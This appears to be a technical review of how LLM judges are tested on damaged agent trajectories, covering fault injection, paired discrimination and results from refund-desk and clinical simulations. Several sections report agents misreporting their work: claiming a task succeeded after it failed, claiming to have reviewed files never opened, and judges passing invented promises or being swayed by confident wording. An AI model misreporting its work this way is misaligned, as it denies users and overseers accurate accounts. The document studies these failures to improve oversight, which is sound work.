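- **Out-of-scope queries:** someone asks a question that the agent lacks the information to answer, such as when a bank will credit the refund.
- **Unexpected transitions:** an action doesn't have the expected effect, so the screen still shows the previous customer.
- **Unachievable goals:** the user asks for something the environment doesn't allow, such as filling in a field that isn't there.
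- **Ill-specified instructions:** the request is ambiguous, incomplete or misleading, but this becomes clear only during the work.
- **Flawed history:** the record contains repeated or failed actions that the agent should notice and correct.
- **Pop-ups:** an advertisement, survey or notification interrupts the task.

Hallucinations are hard to reproduce because two runs of the same task can diverge early. Zhang and colleagues therefore stopped runs just before a risky decision and saved everything the agent could see. They gave each model the same saved context and asked for the next action. A judge model, o4-mini, then scored the action using a prompt written for that situation. It gave 2 for a faithful action, 0 for a hallucinated one, and 1 for anything in between, such as continuing to look for a missing button. By this measure, GPT-4o hallucinated in 33.9% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet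 in 29.0%.

The researchers checked the judge on 160 samples, split about evenly among the three scores. They compared its scores with human labels, ran it twice more at a setting that makes its output more random, and changed the layout of its prompt without changing the meaning.

| Comparison | Agreement on all samples | Agreement on hallucinated samples |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini and human labels | 75.6% | 78.9% |
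| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human labels | 76.9% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and human labels | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| o4-mini, first repeated run | 84.9% | 84.5% |
| o4-mini, second repeated run | 81.9% | 83.1% |
| First changed prompt and original | 87.5% | 95.0% |
| Second changed prompt and original | 77.5% | 85.0% |

With three equally common scores, 75.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.63. The 78.9% is o4-mini's recall on hallucinated actions, and Zhang and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate.

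The second changed prompt, which reordered sections and changed heading levels, altered 22.5% of the judge's scores, although the paper describes the judge as robust. That share is nearly as high as the 24.4% of samples on which o4-mini disagreed with people. A developer who compares two agents should therefore use exactly the same judge prompt for both.

### Claims in the reply

Code can check some parts of an agent's reply. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) test whether every identifier, file path and number in an agent's answer appeared in a tool result. They applied this test to 1,917 runs in which agents had to find functions and classes in Python projects. With the default prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in about half its runs, but none of its correct answers passed the test. Elkoussy and Perez think large models often answered from memory.

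A reply that mentions no names or numbers passes automatically. Elkoussy and Perez told the agents to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse. More replies passed with this instruction, but for the two larger models most of the additional passes were refusals.

They also compared the program with a judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which checked whether the tool results in each run supported every factual claim. The two agreed on 77.6% of runs, but kappa was only 0.09 because both rejected most answers and so would often agree by chance. The program accepted 20.9% and the judge 6.4%.

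Elkoussy and Perez conclude that passing the program's test is necessary but not sufficient for the judge's approval, but their figures suggest that the judge also accepted answers that failed it. If the judge had accepted only answers that passed, the judge and the program would have agreed on 85.5% of runs. They agreed on only 77.6%, which implies that the program rejected about three-fifths of the answers that the judge accepted. Some of these rejections may have been false alarms, so a failed test is better treated as a reason to inspect the run than as proof of hallucination.

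Other claims contain no name or number to search for. "I've confirmed that your order qualifies" is false if the agent never called `check_eligibility`. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files and used a program to determine from the tool results which files each agent had opened. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, received this list with the agent's final reply and any saved report, and only had to decide what the agent claimed to have read.

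In 1,140 runs by twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, agents left at least one file unopened 67.9% of the time. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. Smyth and colleagues call this kind of false claim overclaiming. They distinguish it from hallucination because they check it against the agent's own records, not against the input or world knowledge.

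The same division of work would suit the refund. A program would list the calls, and a judge would decide whether the reply claims an eligibility check, without having to read the whole trajectory. A separate check of the reply is worthwhile because judges that go through the steps rarely check the reply too, as later sections discuss.

### False claims of success

The most harmful false claim in a reply may be that the task is done, because a customer who reads that the refund has gone through has no reason to write again. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and measures it in 9,876 trajectories by eight model families on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

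According to the benchmark, 1,730 of the runs had failed. Advani used a program to search their closing messages for phrases that claim success, such as "successfully", or admit failure, such as "I cannot". The program classified 616 runs as false successes, 753 as honest failures and 361 as ambiguous. Human labels matched the program's on 91.5% of a sample of 200 runs from the first two groups, with a kappa of 0.86.

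Advani then tested whether five judges could tell false successes from real ones, using a separate selection of 295 trajectories that also included honest failures. Advani measured this with AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a higher failure score to a randomly chosen false success than to a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

| Judge | Full trajectory | Best of five prompts |
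|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.573 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.545 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.538 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best when Advani removed the agent's closing message. It scored 0.632 when given the user's scenario, the expected actions and the scoring criteria, so missing information doesn't explain the poor results. A better explanation is that confident wording lowers the failure scores judges give. They consistently gave higher failure scores to failed runs where the agent admitted failure than to those where it claimed success. None of the five judges is among the strongest models of late 2026, and newer models may do better.

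A simple text classifier reached about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. If a company reviewed only the 10% of runs rated most suspicious, it would find 72% of the false successes using the classifier and 13% using the best judge. But Advani trained the classifier on runs with known outcomes, so a company with no labels couldn't train one for its own agent. The classifier's score also fell to 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse.

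Advani repeated the study on 1,879 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate personal apps. The agents had recorded their own status in a database, claiming success in 75.8% of these runs. The best judge scored 0.54 on a sample of 200. Advani presents this as a second failure of the judges, but it is much weaker evidence than the first result because all 200 runs had failed and the prompt asked whether the agent had completed its task. A perfect judge would answer no every time, and if it were equally confident each time, it would score 0.5.

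When a program can read the outcome, it can apply the rule that Advani used to create the labels. For the refund, it would search the reply for a phrase such as "has been refunded" and then look for a successful `issue_refund` result. This would catch an agent that reported a refund after an error, but not one that refunded the wrong order. To catch that, the program would need the expected contents of the database.

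### Finding the step where it began

To fix an agent, a developer needs to know which step went wrong. For *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had people label 693 trajectories, 443 of them hallucinated. The paper defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 13 models, found that step in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for random guessing.

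The models did worst on tool use, a category that includes missing calls and wrong arguments. The five proprietary models averaged 11.6% on it. A skipped eligibility check would belong in this category, but Liu and colleagues count a run as hallucinated only if its final answer is incorrect. They would not count the refund run that skipped the check and still paid the right amount.

These scores probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary runs, because Liu and colleagues discarded every trajectory on which four judge models agreed, leaving the harder cases. People also found the task difficult, and their first labels for the responsible step agreed only 77.9% of the time.

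Showing the trajectory one step at a time raised GPT-5's accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7%, but more than tripled the number of input tokens. Across three models, average accuracy fell from 29.9% on trajectories of up to five steps to 11.4% on those with eleven or more.

Qiu and colleagues published a larger benchmark in November 2026. They inserted faults into real agent trajectories in English and Chinese, then asked 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, first to detect a hallucination and then to name the earliest hallucinated step. Even on detection, the best accuracy was 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese, where a model that always answered "uncertain" would get 50%. These scores are far below the 95% that judges reached on TRACE's test set. One reason may be that they chose subtle faults that wouldn't stop a run. Another is that they scored whole trajectories, so a judge that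 missed a fault got no credit for judging the clean steps around it correctly.

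## Making test cases by damaging correct trajectories

Qiu and colleagues knew where the errors in their trajectories were because they had inserted them. The same method can test any judge. If a developer deletes the eligibility check from a correct refund run, the new run is faulty, and the developer knows what and where the fault is without reading the run. One correct run can produce many such test cases, each with its own label.

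The labels are reliable only if the original run was correct and the edit made it worse. If the original already had a fault, a judge that rightly flags it will be scored as raising a false alarm. If the edit did no harm, a judge that rightly passes the edited run will be scored as missing an error.

Software testers have used this idea for decades under the name mutation testing, and both Mohammadi and *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* trace their methods to a 1978 paper on it by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward. A tester makes one small change to a working program, such as replacing "less than" with "at most", and runs the program's tests. If every test still passes, the tests have missed a defect, unless the change left the program's behaviour unchanged. Testers call such programs equivalent mutants, and no test can or should detect them. Changing a correct trajectory can likewise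 produce one that is still correct.

Researchers later applied the method to language models that grade text. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes FBI, a 2024 benchmark of answers with damaged facts, reasoning, coherence or instruction following. The models grading those answers often failed to detect the drop in quality. Trajectories are harder to damage than single answers because each step depends on earlier ones, so changing one step can make later ones impossible.

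### Which edits make a trajectory worse

KC's *BabelJudge* has nine edits for trajectories, including corrupting an argument, swapping one tool for another, adding an invented call and removing a step. The table shows these four applied to the refund run, along with three other edits a developer might try.

| Edit | Example | When the run may be no worse |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt an argument | pays 4,000 dollars instead of 40 | the new value means the same as the old one |
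| Swap a tool | looks up the order again instead of checking eligibility | the other tool does the same job |
| Add an invented call | calls `reverse_charge`, which doesn't exist | never, though the customer may be unaffected |
| Remove a step | skips the eligibility check | the step was redundant |
| Repeat a step | looks up the order twice | the second lookup is a sensible precaution |
| Reorder steps | looks up the order before the customer | neither step needs the other's result |
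| Alter a tool's result | the lookup returns 45 dollars instead of 40 | the agent's conduct is still reasonable |

*BabelJudge* asks a judge to choose between the reference and the damaged copy, so the copy has to be strictly worse. Suppose a reference run needlessly looks up an order twice, and an edit removes the second lookup. The copy is then shorter and just as correct. A judge would be right to prefer it, but the test would count that choice as an error.

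A dependency graph helps prevent this. If it requires `check_eligibility` before `issue_refund`, deleting the only eligibility check is always a fault. The graph also shows which reorderings are harmful.

Edits to arguments need a similar check. An automatic edit that changed only capitalization or a date format would be harmless, but the result would still be labeled "faulty". Changing the refund amount or the order number is safer. Tool swaps can go wrong too, as with the two jurisdictional-limit tools in *AgentJudgeBench*.

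Altering a tool's result is the least reliable of the seven edits because it changes what the environment did and leaves the agent's actions unchanged. The correct verdict therefore depends on what the agent did next. If the eligibility check now returns "not eligible" and the agent still pays, the agent has acted against the evidence, and the record contains a real fault. But if the order lookup now returns 45 dollars, the eligibility check confirms that figure and the agent refunds 45 dollars, the agent has followed the procedure. The error is in the shop's database, so a judge evaluating the agent's conduct should pass the run.

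*SSCBench* (2026), a study of fault-injection tests for agents, examines whether evidence against the false fact reached the agent before it first relied on that fact. If an altered lookup returns 45 dollars and the agent pays that amount after seeing a receipt for 40, it has ignored a contradiction, but if it sees the receipt only after paying, it had no reason to doubt the lookup. A developer who alters results should therefore record when any contrary evidence appeared, or label the case as a fault in the tool.

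### The scores built on these edits

*BabelJudge*'s tool accuracy and hallucination detection both count how often the judge prefers the reference, the first over copies with wrong calls and the second over copies with an invented call. Restricting the count to pairs with a corrupted argument gives argument accuracy. (KC also defines a measure of length bias, which needs separate treatment.)

A judge that always answered "A" would score 0.5, so zero is not the natural baseline for these scores. Because the judge sees each pair in both orders, it would pick the reference in half of the comparisons. A judge that always answered "tie" would score 0 if ties count as misses.

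Adding an invented call makes the trajectory longer, and removing a step makes it shorter. A judge that always picked the shorter run would therefore get a perfect score on invented calls and zero on missing steps. Corrupting arguments or swapping tools doesn't change the number of steps, so scores on those edits are easier to interpret.

None of these scores measures the judge's false-alarm rate, which is how often it flags a correct run. A judge can prefer the reference in every pair and still flag both runs when it reads them separately. A company that wants to use the judge to flag individual runs needs to test it on individual runs, including the undamaged originals.

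KC's June 2026 paper defines the edits and the scores but reports no results for agents. Its experiments tested a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, on damaged text answers in English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili, so evidence on how well judges detect damaged trajectories has to come from other studies.

### Editing the text or replaying the calls

The easiest way to damage a trajectory is to edit its text, which requires no access to the agent or its tools. This works well for some faults. For example, a developer can add "and we've sent you a voucher" to the final reply without changing anything else.

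Tool calls are harder to edit because the recorded results belong to the original calls. Suppose the developer changes the order number in step 2 from 5512 to 5521 but leaves the result unchanged. The record then shows an agent asking for one order and receiving another. A judge might flag the run because the record looks corrupted, or pass it because the agent still got the right kettle. Neither verdict shows whether the judge can detect a wrong order number.

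Replaying the calls solves this. Mohammadi edits the list of calls at one step and reruns the whole list in a fresh copy of the simulated support desk. If the edited call looks up the policy for an invented product, the lookup fails and the failure appears in the record. The simulation must also allow the fault to happen. Mohammadi's refund tool pays without checking eligibility, as a real payment service would, because a tool that refused ineligible refunds would make it impossible to test whether judges notice a skipped check.

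However, replaying a run does not update what the agent wrote. In 75 of Mohammadi's 300 faulty runs, the agent refunds the full order total while its reply still states the smaller, authorised amount. When a language model drove the agent, its reply stated the amount it had refunded in all 20 cases. A judge that reads the steps of an injected run can therefore catch the fault more easily, by noticing a mismatch that real runs would rarely contain.

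*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* damaged runs in which agents read and write hospital records, and updated the final answer to match each edit. For example, if an edit multiplies a potassium dose by ten and the answer mentions the dose, the answer changes too. The study replayed only the edited reads. It didn't need to replay edited orders because its test server acknowledges an order without saving it, so later results stay the same.

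A replay can also differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the edit, such as randomness or hidden state in the environment. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes how an earlier method, ReplayRCA, controls for this by comparing each changed action with a replay of the original action. If replaying the unedited refund run gives different results, the developer can't attribute a difference in the edited run to the edit.

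### Letting the agent continue after the fault

Some researchers insert a fault and then let the agent continue. The later steps are more natural because the agent reacts to the fault. But the agent may also repair the fault or make a second one, and then the original label no longer describes the run. In the refund case, an agent that skipped the eligibility check might do it just before paying.

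Many of these studies keep a case only if the task fails after the damage. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrupted one action in a successful run, re-simulated the rest, and discarded the case if the run still succeeded. *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark of 12,326 failed trajectories, replays the successful steps exactly up to the point where it inserts the fault. According to *ReCast* (2026), it too keeps only faults that turn success into failure. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) reruns the steps after a fault and leaves recovered runs out of its accuracy score, because they contain no final failure to explain.

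This rule makes sense for finding which step caused a failure. It is much less suited to testing whether a judge can spot bad conduct, because it removes every fault that happened to do no harm. It would remove the refund without an eligibility check, for example.

The rule can remove a large share of the cases. *VERSE* (2026), a system that improves the software around an agent, injected 3,868 valid single faults into 297 solved runs and replayed them. Only 1,382 runs, about 36%, turned from success into failure, so keeping only those would discard nearly two-thirds of the faults. Some of the discarded edits may have been harmless, but others may have been errors that didn't stop the agent from succeeding. Checking each edit against a written rule, rather than checking only the outcome, can separate the two.

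### Having a model rewrite the transcript

A language model can create faults that are hard to program, such as an agent that gradually drifts from its instructions over several messages. Dev and colleagues, at the RAND Corporation, built this into their Judge Reliability Harness, an open-source library for testing judges. Its agentic mode takes the log of an agent run and the rubric that the judge will apply, and then several models share the work:

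1. A planner reads the transcript and lists edits to particular messages.
2. An editor makes the edits one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account.
3. A summarizer keeps track of the changed conversation so that later edits fit it.
4. An optional verifier checks whether the finished transcript has reached the intended verdict.

A person can then accept, correct or reject the result. The harness can damage a transcript until it violates the rubric or improve one until it satisfies the rubric. It edits stored logs without running the changed calls, so the consistency of the record depends on how well the models write.

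Dev and colleagues tested four judges on AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures how agents respond to harmful requests such as fraud or harassment. They made 16 degraded and 16 improved transcripts, with two of each from every harm category.

| Judge | Correct on degraded transcripts | Correct on improved transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
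| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

Claude Opus 4.5 missed five violations, and the others missed two each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged four improved transcripts, and the others flagged one each. Dev and colleagues interpret these as different weaknesses, but each is a difference of three transcripts, which could easily arise by chance in samples of 16. All four models are also well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

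The researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 for this benchmark because Sonnet's scores often contradicted its written reasoning in early trials. Developers can check their own judges for the same problem without labels.

The human corrections are more informative than the judges' scores. Reviewers had to change at least one message in 14 of the 16 degraded transcripts, but in only 2 of the 16 improved ones. Dev and colleagues attribute this mainly to the safety guardrails of GPT-4o, the model that rewrote the transcripts. GPT-4o might do better at edits that don't require harmful content, such as making an agent skip an eligibility check. Still, anyone who had used the degraded transcripts without review would have tested the judges on material that the reviewers considered inaccurate or unrealistic.

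GPT-4o was also one of the four judges, so it was assessing transcripts it had partly written. This may have made the faults easier or harder for it to recognize. Using a different model for the edits would remove that doubt.

### When the edit leaves a trace

Even a real, well-placed fault can make a bad test if other clues reveal it. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) looked for such clues in *Who&When Pro*. That benchmark creates a fault by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, so the agent writes the mistaken step itself.

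Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier to find the faulty step. It scored each step separately, so it couldn't compare a claim with earlier evidence. Given only the agent's reasoning, it found the faulty step in all 311 runs from a text-game agent. It also found the faulty step in 95.2% of 3,276 runs from another agent system. For the text-game agent, the classifier relied heavily on common words such as "already", "so" and "now".

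The text-game runs had a second clue to where the fault was. The agent's reasoning stopped after the inserted fault, so picking the last step with any reasoning identified the faulty step in 310 of 311 cases. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, was right only 58.8% of the time.

To test whether judges used this second clue, Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. The judges they had trained on the benchmark's labels had been nearly perfect, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. Judges without this training lost at most 9 points. Traces of editing are therefore most dangerous when a developer trains a judge on damaged trajectories and then tests it on more of them. An ordinary prompted judge seems less likely to exploit these traces, though the experiment covered only three such models on this agent's runs.

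Mistakes that agents make on their own may not carry the same clues. Xu and Gao also examined AFTraj, a benchmark with both injected and natural failures. A classifier that saw only the current turn located 65.7% of the injected failures and 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of the injected failures and 54.5% of the natural ones. The tasks may explain part of the classifier's gap, because every coding failure in the test was injected and most failures in the agentic tasks were natural. Among the agentic tasks alone, the gap shrank to 12.5 points and could have been due to chance.

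Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, propose five conditions that injected faults should meet before anyone treats them as evidence:

- The fault matches a documented kind of failure.
- No simple rule based on how the fault was made can find it.
- Damaged and clean runs are otherwise similar.
- The labels don't come from a detector.
- People confirm that the fault is real.

Zhao and colleagues' own data didn't meet these conditions. In the first dataset, they changed which earlier step a later step relied on. This broke a pattern that held in every clean run, so a rule that checked for the pattern found every fault. They then made a second dataset by changing argument values and recomputing the dependencies from the edited record. That removed the clue, but the results on the first three conditions were inconclusive, and neither dataset has yet passed human review. They therefore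 use both datasets only to study how detectors behave, not as evidence of which detector is better.

### A procedure

These studies suggest five steps for building a test set.

**1. Confirming that the parent is correct.** The parent is the run that the developer will damage, and its steps should be correct as well as its outcome. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* started with 1,260 agent runs, of which the benchmark's own grader accepted 587. A stricter program found that in nine of those, the agent had correctly placed no order but had never looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision. The study accepted a parent only if it passed both the grader and the stricter program. Where suitable agent runs were scarce, it used scripted ones, which made up 56 of the 193 parents and 32 of the 34 that involved medication orders. Scripted runs are easier to verify but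 may read differently from an agent's own, so it helps to report results for the two groups separately.

**2. Each test case gets one edit that breaks a written rule.** For the refund, the rule might be "check eligibility before paying", and the edit would delete the check. If a run had two faults, a judge's flag wouldn't show which one triggered it. Two faults are also more likely to make the run fail. In the *VERSE* experiments, pairs of faults turned 81% of solved runs into failures, more than either fault did alone.

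**3. Replay the edited calls in a fresh environment.** The developer should also replay the unedited run to confirm that it still gives the original results. If the edit changes a value that the agent would normally report, such as the amount refunded, the agent's reply should change to match, unless the mismatch is the fault being tested, as in a test of false claims.

**4. Each test case should record the fault's type and step, and the correct trajectory it came from.** A missing call has no step of its own, so omissions need a convention for assigning one. Mohammadi assigns a skipped eligibility check to the refund that follows it. When the agent stops too early, Mohammadi assigns the fault to the last step it took, so a judge that names the missing next step gets no credit for locating the fault. Accepting either answer would be fairer. Each test case should also record whether the edit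 changed the reply and whether it changed the final state, so that the developer can later separate out the faults that a given judge could not have detected.

**5. Discarding edits that change nothing.** Mohammadi's code automatically tests that every damaged run differs from its parent. This catches edits that failed to apply, but misses edits that don't change the meaning, such as replacing "5 March" with "March 5". To catch those, the developer can run the rule from step 2 on both versions and keep the pair only if the parent passes and the damaged copy fails. Comparing final states instead would wrongly discard the refund without an eligibility check, which leaves the final state unchanged but belongs in the test set.

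Harmless edits are still useful if the edited runs are labeled correct. The clinical study deliberately made 60 such edits by reordering the fields of a request or adding a trailing zero to a number, and confirmed with both programs that the runs were still correct. A judge that flags these runs more often than the originals is reacting to the editing itself, so its score on the damaged runs will be too high.

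## Measuring whether a judge detects the damage

Suppose a developer has 100 damaged trajectories and their 100 clean parents, the correct runs they were made from. A judge flags 60 of the damaged runs and 55 of the parents. Its recall is 0.60, but it would have flagged almost as many runs without the damage. Its paired discrimination is the difference between the two flag rates, 0.05. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge whose flags don't depend on the damage scores about 0, whether it flags everything, nothing or a random half.

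The same number comes from counting pairs:

| | Judge flags the parent | Judge passes the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the damaged copy | 45 pairs | 15 pairs |
| Judge passes the damaged copy | 10 pairs | 30 pairs |

Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which the judge flags only the damaged copy, minus the share in which it flags only the parent. Here the judge flags only the damaged copy in 15 of the 100 pairs and only the parent in 10, so its paired discrimination is 0.05. The 45 pairs in which it flags both runs raise its recall but not its paired discrimination.

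Subtracting the judge's overall false-alarm rate from its recall is not quite the same as measuring paired discrimination, because judges flag some kinds of task more often than others. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, six open-weight judges flagged 95% of runs missing a required laboratory check and about 6% of all clean parents, a difference of 0.89. But paired discrimination on this fault was at most 0.74, so the judges must have flagged at least a fifth of the parents of these runs.

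### Six faults and five judges

In August 2026, Mohammadi used paired discrimination to test five judges on the simulated support desk. The desk has seven tools, which find customers, look up orders, read refund policies, check eligibility, pay refunds, escalate cases and send replies. In two of the six scenarios, the customer is due a refund, either in full or minus a restocking fee. In the other four, the agent must escalate because the refund period has expired, the item is non-refundable, the order belongs to someone else or the shop has already refunded it.

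A fixed script plays the correct agent. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, refunds or escalates, and replies. Mohammadi used 100 of these correct runs and 50 damaged runs for each of six faults:

| Fault | What the edit does | Does the reply change? | Is the refund or escalation still right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | no | yes |
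| Invented argument | requests the policy for a product that doesn't exist | no | yes |
| Skipped check | refunds the order total without checking eligibility | no | only if a full refund was due |
| Ignored result | refunds the order total although a fee applies | no | no |
| Early stop | stops before refunding or escalating | yes | no |
| Invented promise | adds a false sentence to the reply | yes | yes |

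The first of the five judges is a program with eight rules. The second is Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model from 2024, which receives only the request and the final reply. The third is the same model, but it receives the whole trajectory and a prompt to check every step. The fourth is Llama 3.1 8B with the same step-checking prompt. The fifth takes a majority vote over three runs of the step-checking Qwen model.

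| Judge | Recall | False-alarm rate | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rules | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 14B, reply only | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 14B, checks steps | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Llama 8B, checks steps | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 14B, majority of three | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Ranked by recall, the best judge is the 8B model, which can't tell a faulty run from a correct one. (The last column covers the 251 faults whose parents were among the 100 clean runs, so it differs slightly from recall minus false alarms.)

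### Recall with no detection behind it

The reply-only judge flagged 34% of runs with a wrong tool, 34% with an invented argument, 74% with a skipped check and 76% with an ignored result. None of these faults changes the reply, so the judge received the same text for each damaged run as for its parent. It was equally likely to flag either one, so its expected paired discrimination is zero. In the August runs, its verdicts matched on all 151 of these pairs.

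This judge's recall came from flagging certain kinds of case whether or not the run was damaged. Among the clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee and 10 of 16 orders already refunded, but none of the other 50. Its recall on skipped checks and ignored results was high only because Mohammadi's code could insert those two faults only where a refund was due, which is where the judge raised most of its false alarms.

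In October, Mohammadi ran the same model and prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model. Recall on the four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, a drop of up to 54 percentage points, while paired discrimination stayed at zero. A developer who tracked only recall would have concluded that the judge had become much worse at detecting these faults, when in fact it could not detect them in either run.

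Reporting recall separately for harmful and harmless faults doesn't solve the problem, because recall ignores how often the judge flags the clean parents. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing escalation, and 45% of those that didn't. After accounting for its flags on the clean parents, these figures fall to 0.39 and 0.05. The judge's remaining ability to tell faulty trajectories from clean ones came entirely from early stops and invented promises, the two faults that change the reply.

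### What the step-checking judge missed

The step-checking Qwen judge flagged all 200 runs with faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. A mismatch between the amount paid and the amount stated in the reply could have given away 75 of the faulty runs, but the other 125 had no such mismatch. The judge also flagged 48 of the 50 runs that stopped early.

The judge flagged only 9 of the 50 invented promises. Mohammadi had written four false sentences and added one to each reply. The judge caught the offer of a 10-euro voucher all eight times it appeared. The other three sentences promised a replacement, a cancelled subscription and a courier, and the judge caught them in only one of 42 replies. Because the 50 test cases repeated the same four sentences, the 18% recall depends heavily on how often the voucher came up. A test like this needs many different false claims.

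By a keyword count, the judge's explanations mentioned the reply in 39 of the 41 misses, and in 11 they named the invented claim and accepted it, so the judge hadn't simply skipped the reply. In one case, it went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and with 92% confidence passed a reply about a subscription that appears nowhere in the record.

LLM judges of hospital agents had similar trouble. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, the hardest of eight faults to detect was a clinical value that contradicted the patient's record. Paired discrimination for this fault was 0.45 even when the judges could see the record. In nine of 40 reviewed verdicts that passed a trajectory as safe, the judge had noted the contradiction. A prompt that specifies which discrepancies count as faults might correct some of these verdicts, though the study didn't test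 that.

The 8B judge flagged 397 of the 400 trajectories. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.85, but flagging everything earns about the same when three-quarters of the runs are faulty. It named the correct step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so it used some information from the trajectories even though its yes-or-no verdict was useless. Its small size may not fully explain the poor verdicts, since Qwen3 8B reached 0.67 with the full trajectory in the clinical study, using a different prompt and different tasks.

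### What the judge sees and what it is asked

Mohammadi's reply-only and step-checking judges differ in their instructions and in the input they receive. To separate the effects of the two, Mohammadi tested all four combinations in October with the same Qwen model, after publishing predictions. This time the model also judged the missing parents, so every fault had a pair.

| What the judge sees | What it is asked to judge | False-alarm rate | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Paired discrimination, reply changed |
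|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | the reply | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Reply only | each step | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| Every step | the reply | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Every step | each step | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The judge needed to see the steps to detect faults that didn't affect the reply. When it saw the steps, it caught many of these faults, even though it was told to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason. It flagged all 100 runs with a skipped check or an ignored result, 32 of the 50 with an invented argument, and 6 of the 50 with the wrong tool. Telling it to check each step made a difference only for invented arguments and wrong tools, which do less damage.

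When a fault did change the reply, neither what the judge saw nor what it was told to do made a difference that Mohammadi could distinguish from chance. For invented promises, discrimination was 0.26 when the judge saw every step and assessed the reply, and 0.18 when it checked each step.

The clinical study divided the view more finely. All four rows here use an instruction to examine each step, and the figures are averages over the six judges:

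| What the judge sees | False-alarm rate | Paired discrimination, answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | 0.54 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Plus tool calls | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Plus tool results | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Plus the agent's reasoning | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Tool results helped most where the agent had misreported a value, since a judge without them has nothing to compare the value with. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it lowered discrimination on misreported values by 0.18. The agent's account of its own work may have biased the judges in its favor, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

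Extra information can do far more harm when it is incomplete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges could detect that an answer cited a technical standard that a newer one had replaced. Given only descriptions of the two documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. Given an additional official-looking record that wrongly listed the old standard as in force, it caught 1. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9. The study tested single answers rather than trajectories, but an agent's tool results can also be out of date, and a judge that relies on them will miss the same kind of error.

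### Voting over repeated runs

Taking a majority vote over three runs tripled the time Mohammadi's step-checking judge took, from about 10 to 30 seconds per trajectory, with no measurable gain. Voting removes errors that vary from run to run, but most of this judge's errors recurred across runs. For 32 of the 42 invented promises the vote missed, none of the three runs had flagged the trajectory.

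Flagging a trajectory when at least one of the judge's three runs flagged it would have raised recall on invented promises from 18% to 36%, with false alarms on 2% of clean trajectories. Mohammadi thought of this rule after seeing the votes, so it needs to be tested on new data.

Combining all six judges in the clinical study raised paired discrimination only from 0.81, for the best single judge, to about 0.85. The gain was small even though one might expect different models to make more varied errors than one model run three times.

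### Detecting, locating and naming a fault

A judge can be right that a run is faulty and wrong about what happened. Mohammadi's step-checking judge got fewer faults right as the question became more specific:

| What the judge got right | Faults out of 300 |
|---|---|
| The run is faulty | 257 |
| The run is faulty, and this is the step | 217 |
| The run is faulty, and this is the type of fault | 183 |

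The labelling rules explain much of the decline. For the five kinds of fault that involve a step the agent took, the judge located all 209 faults it detected. All 40 of its location errors were on early stops, where the fault is a missing action. It also labelled 35 of the 50 invented arguments "wrong tool", which is defensible because requesting the policy for a nonexistent product is also a useless call. A company that sorts faults into categories on a dashboard should measure the judge's categorization accuracy separately from its detection rate.

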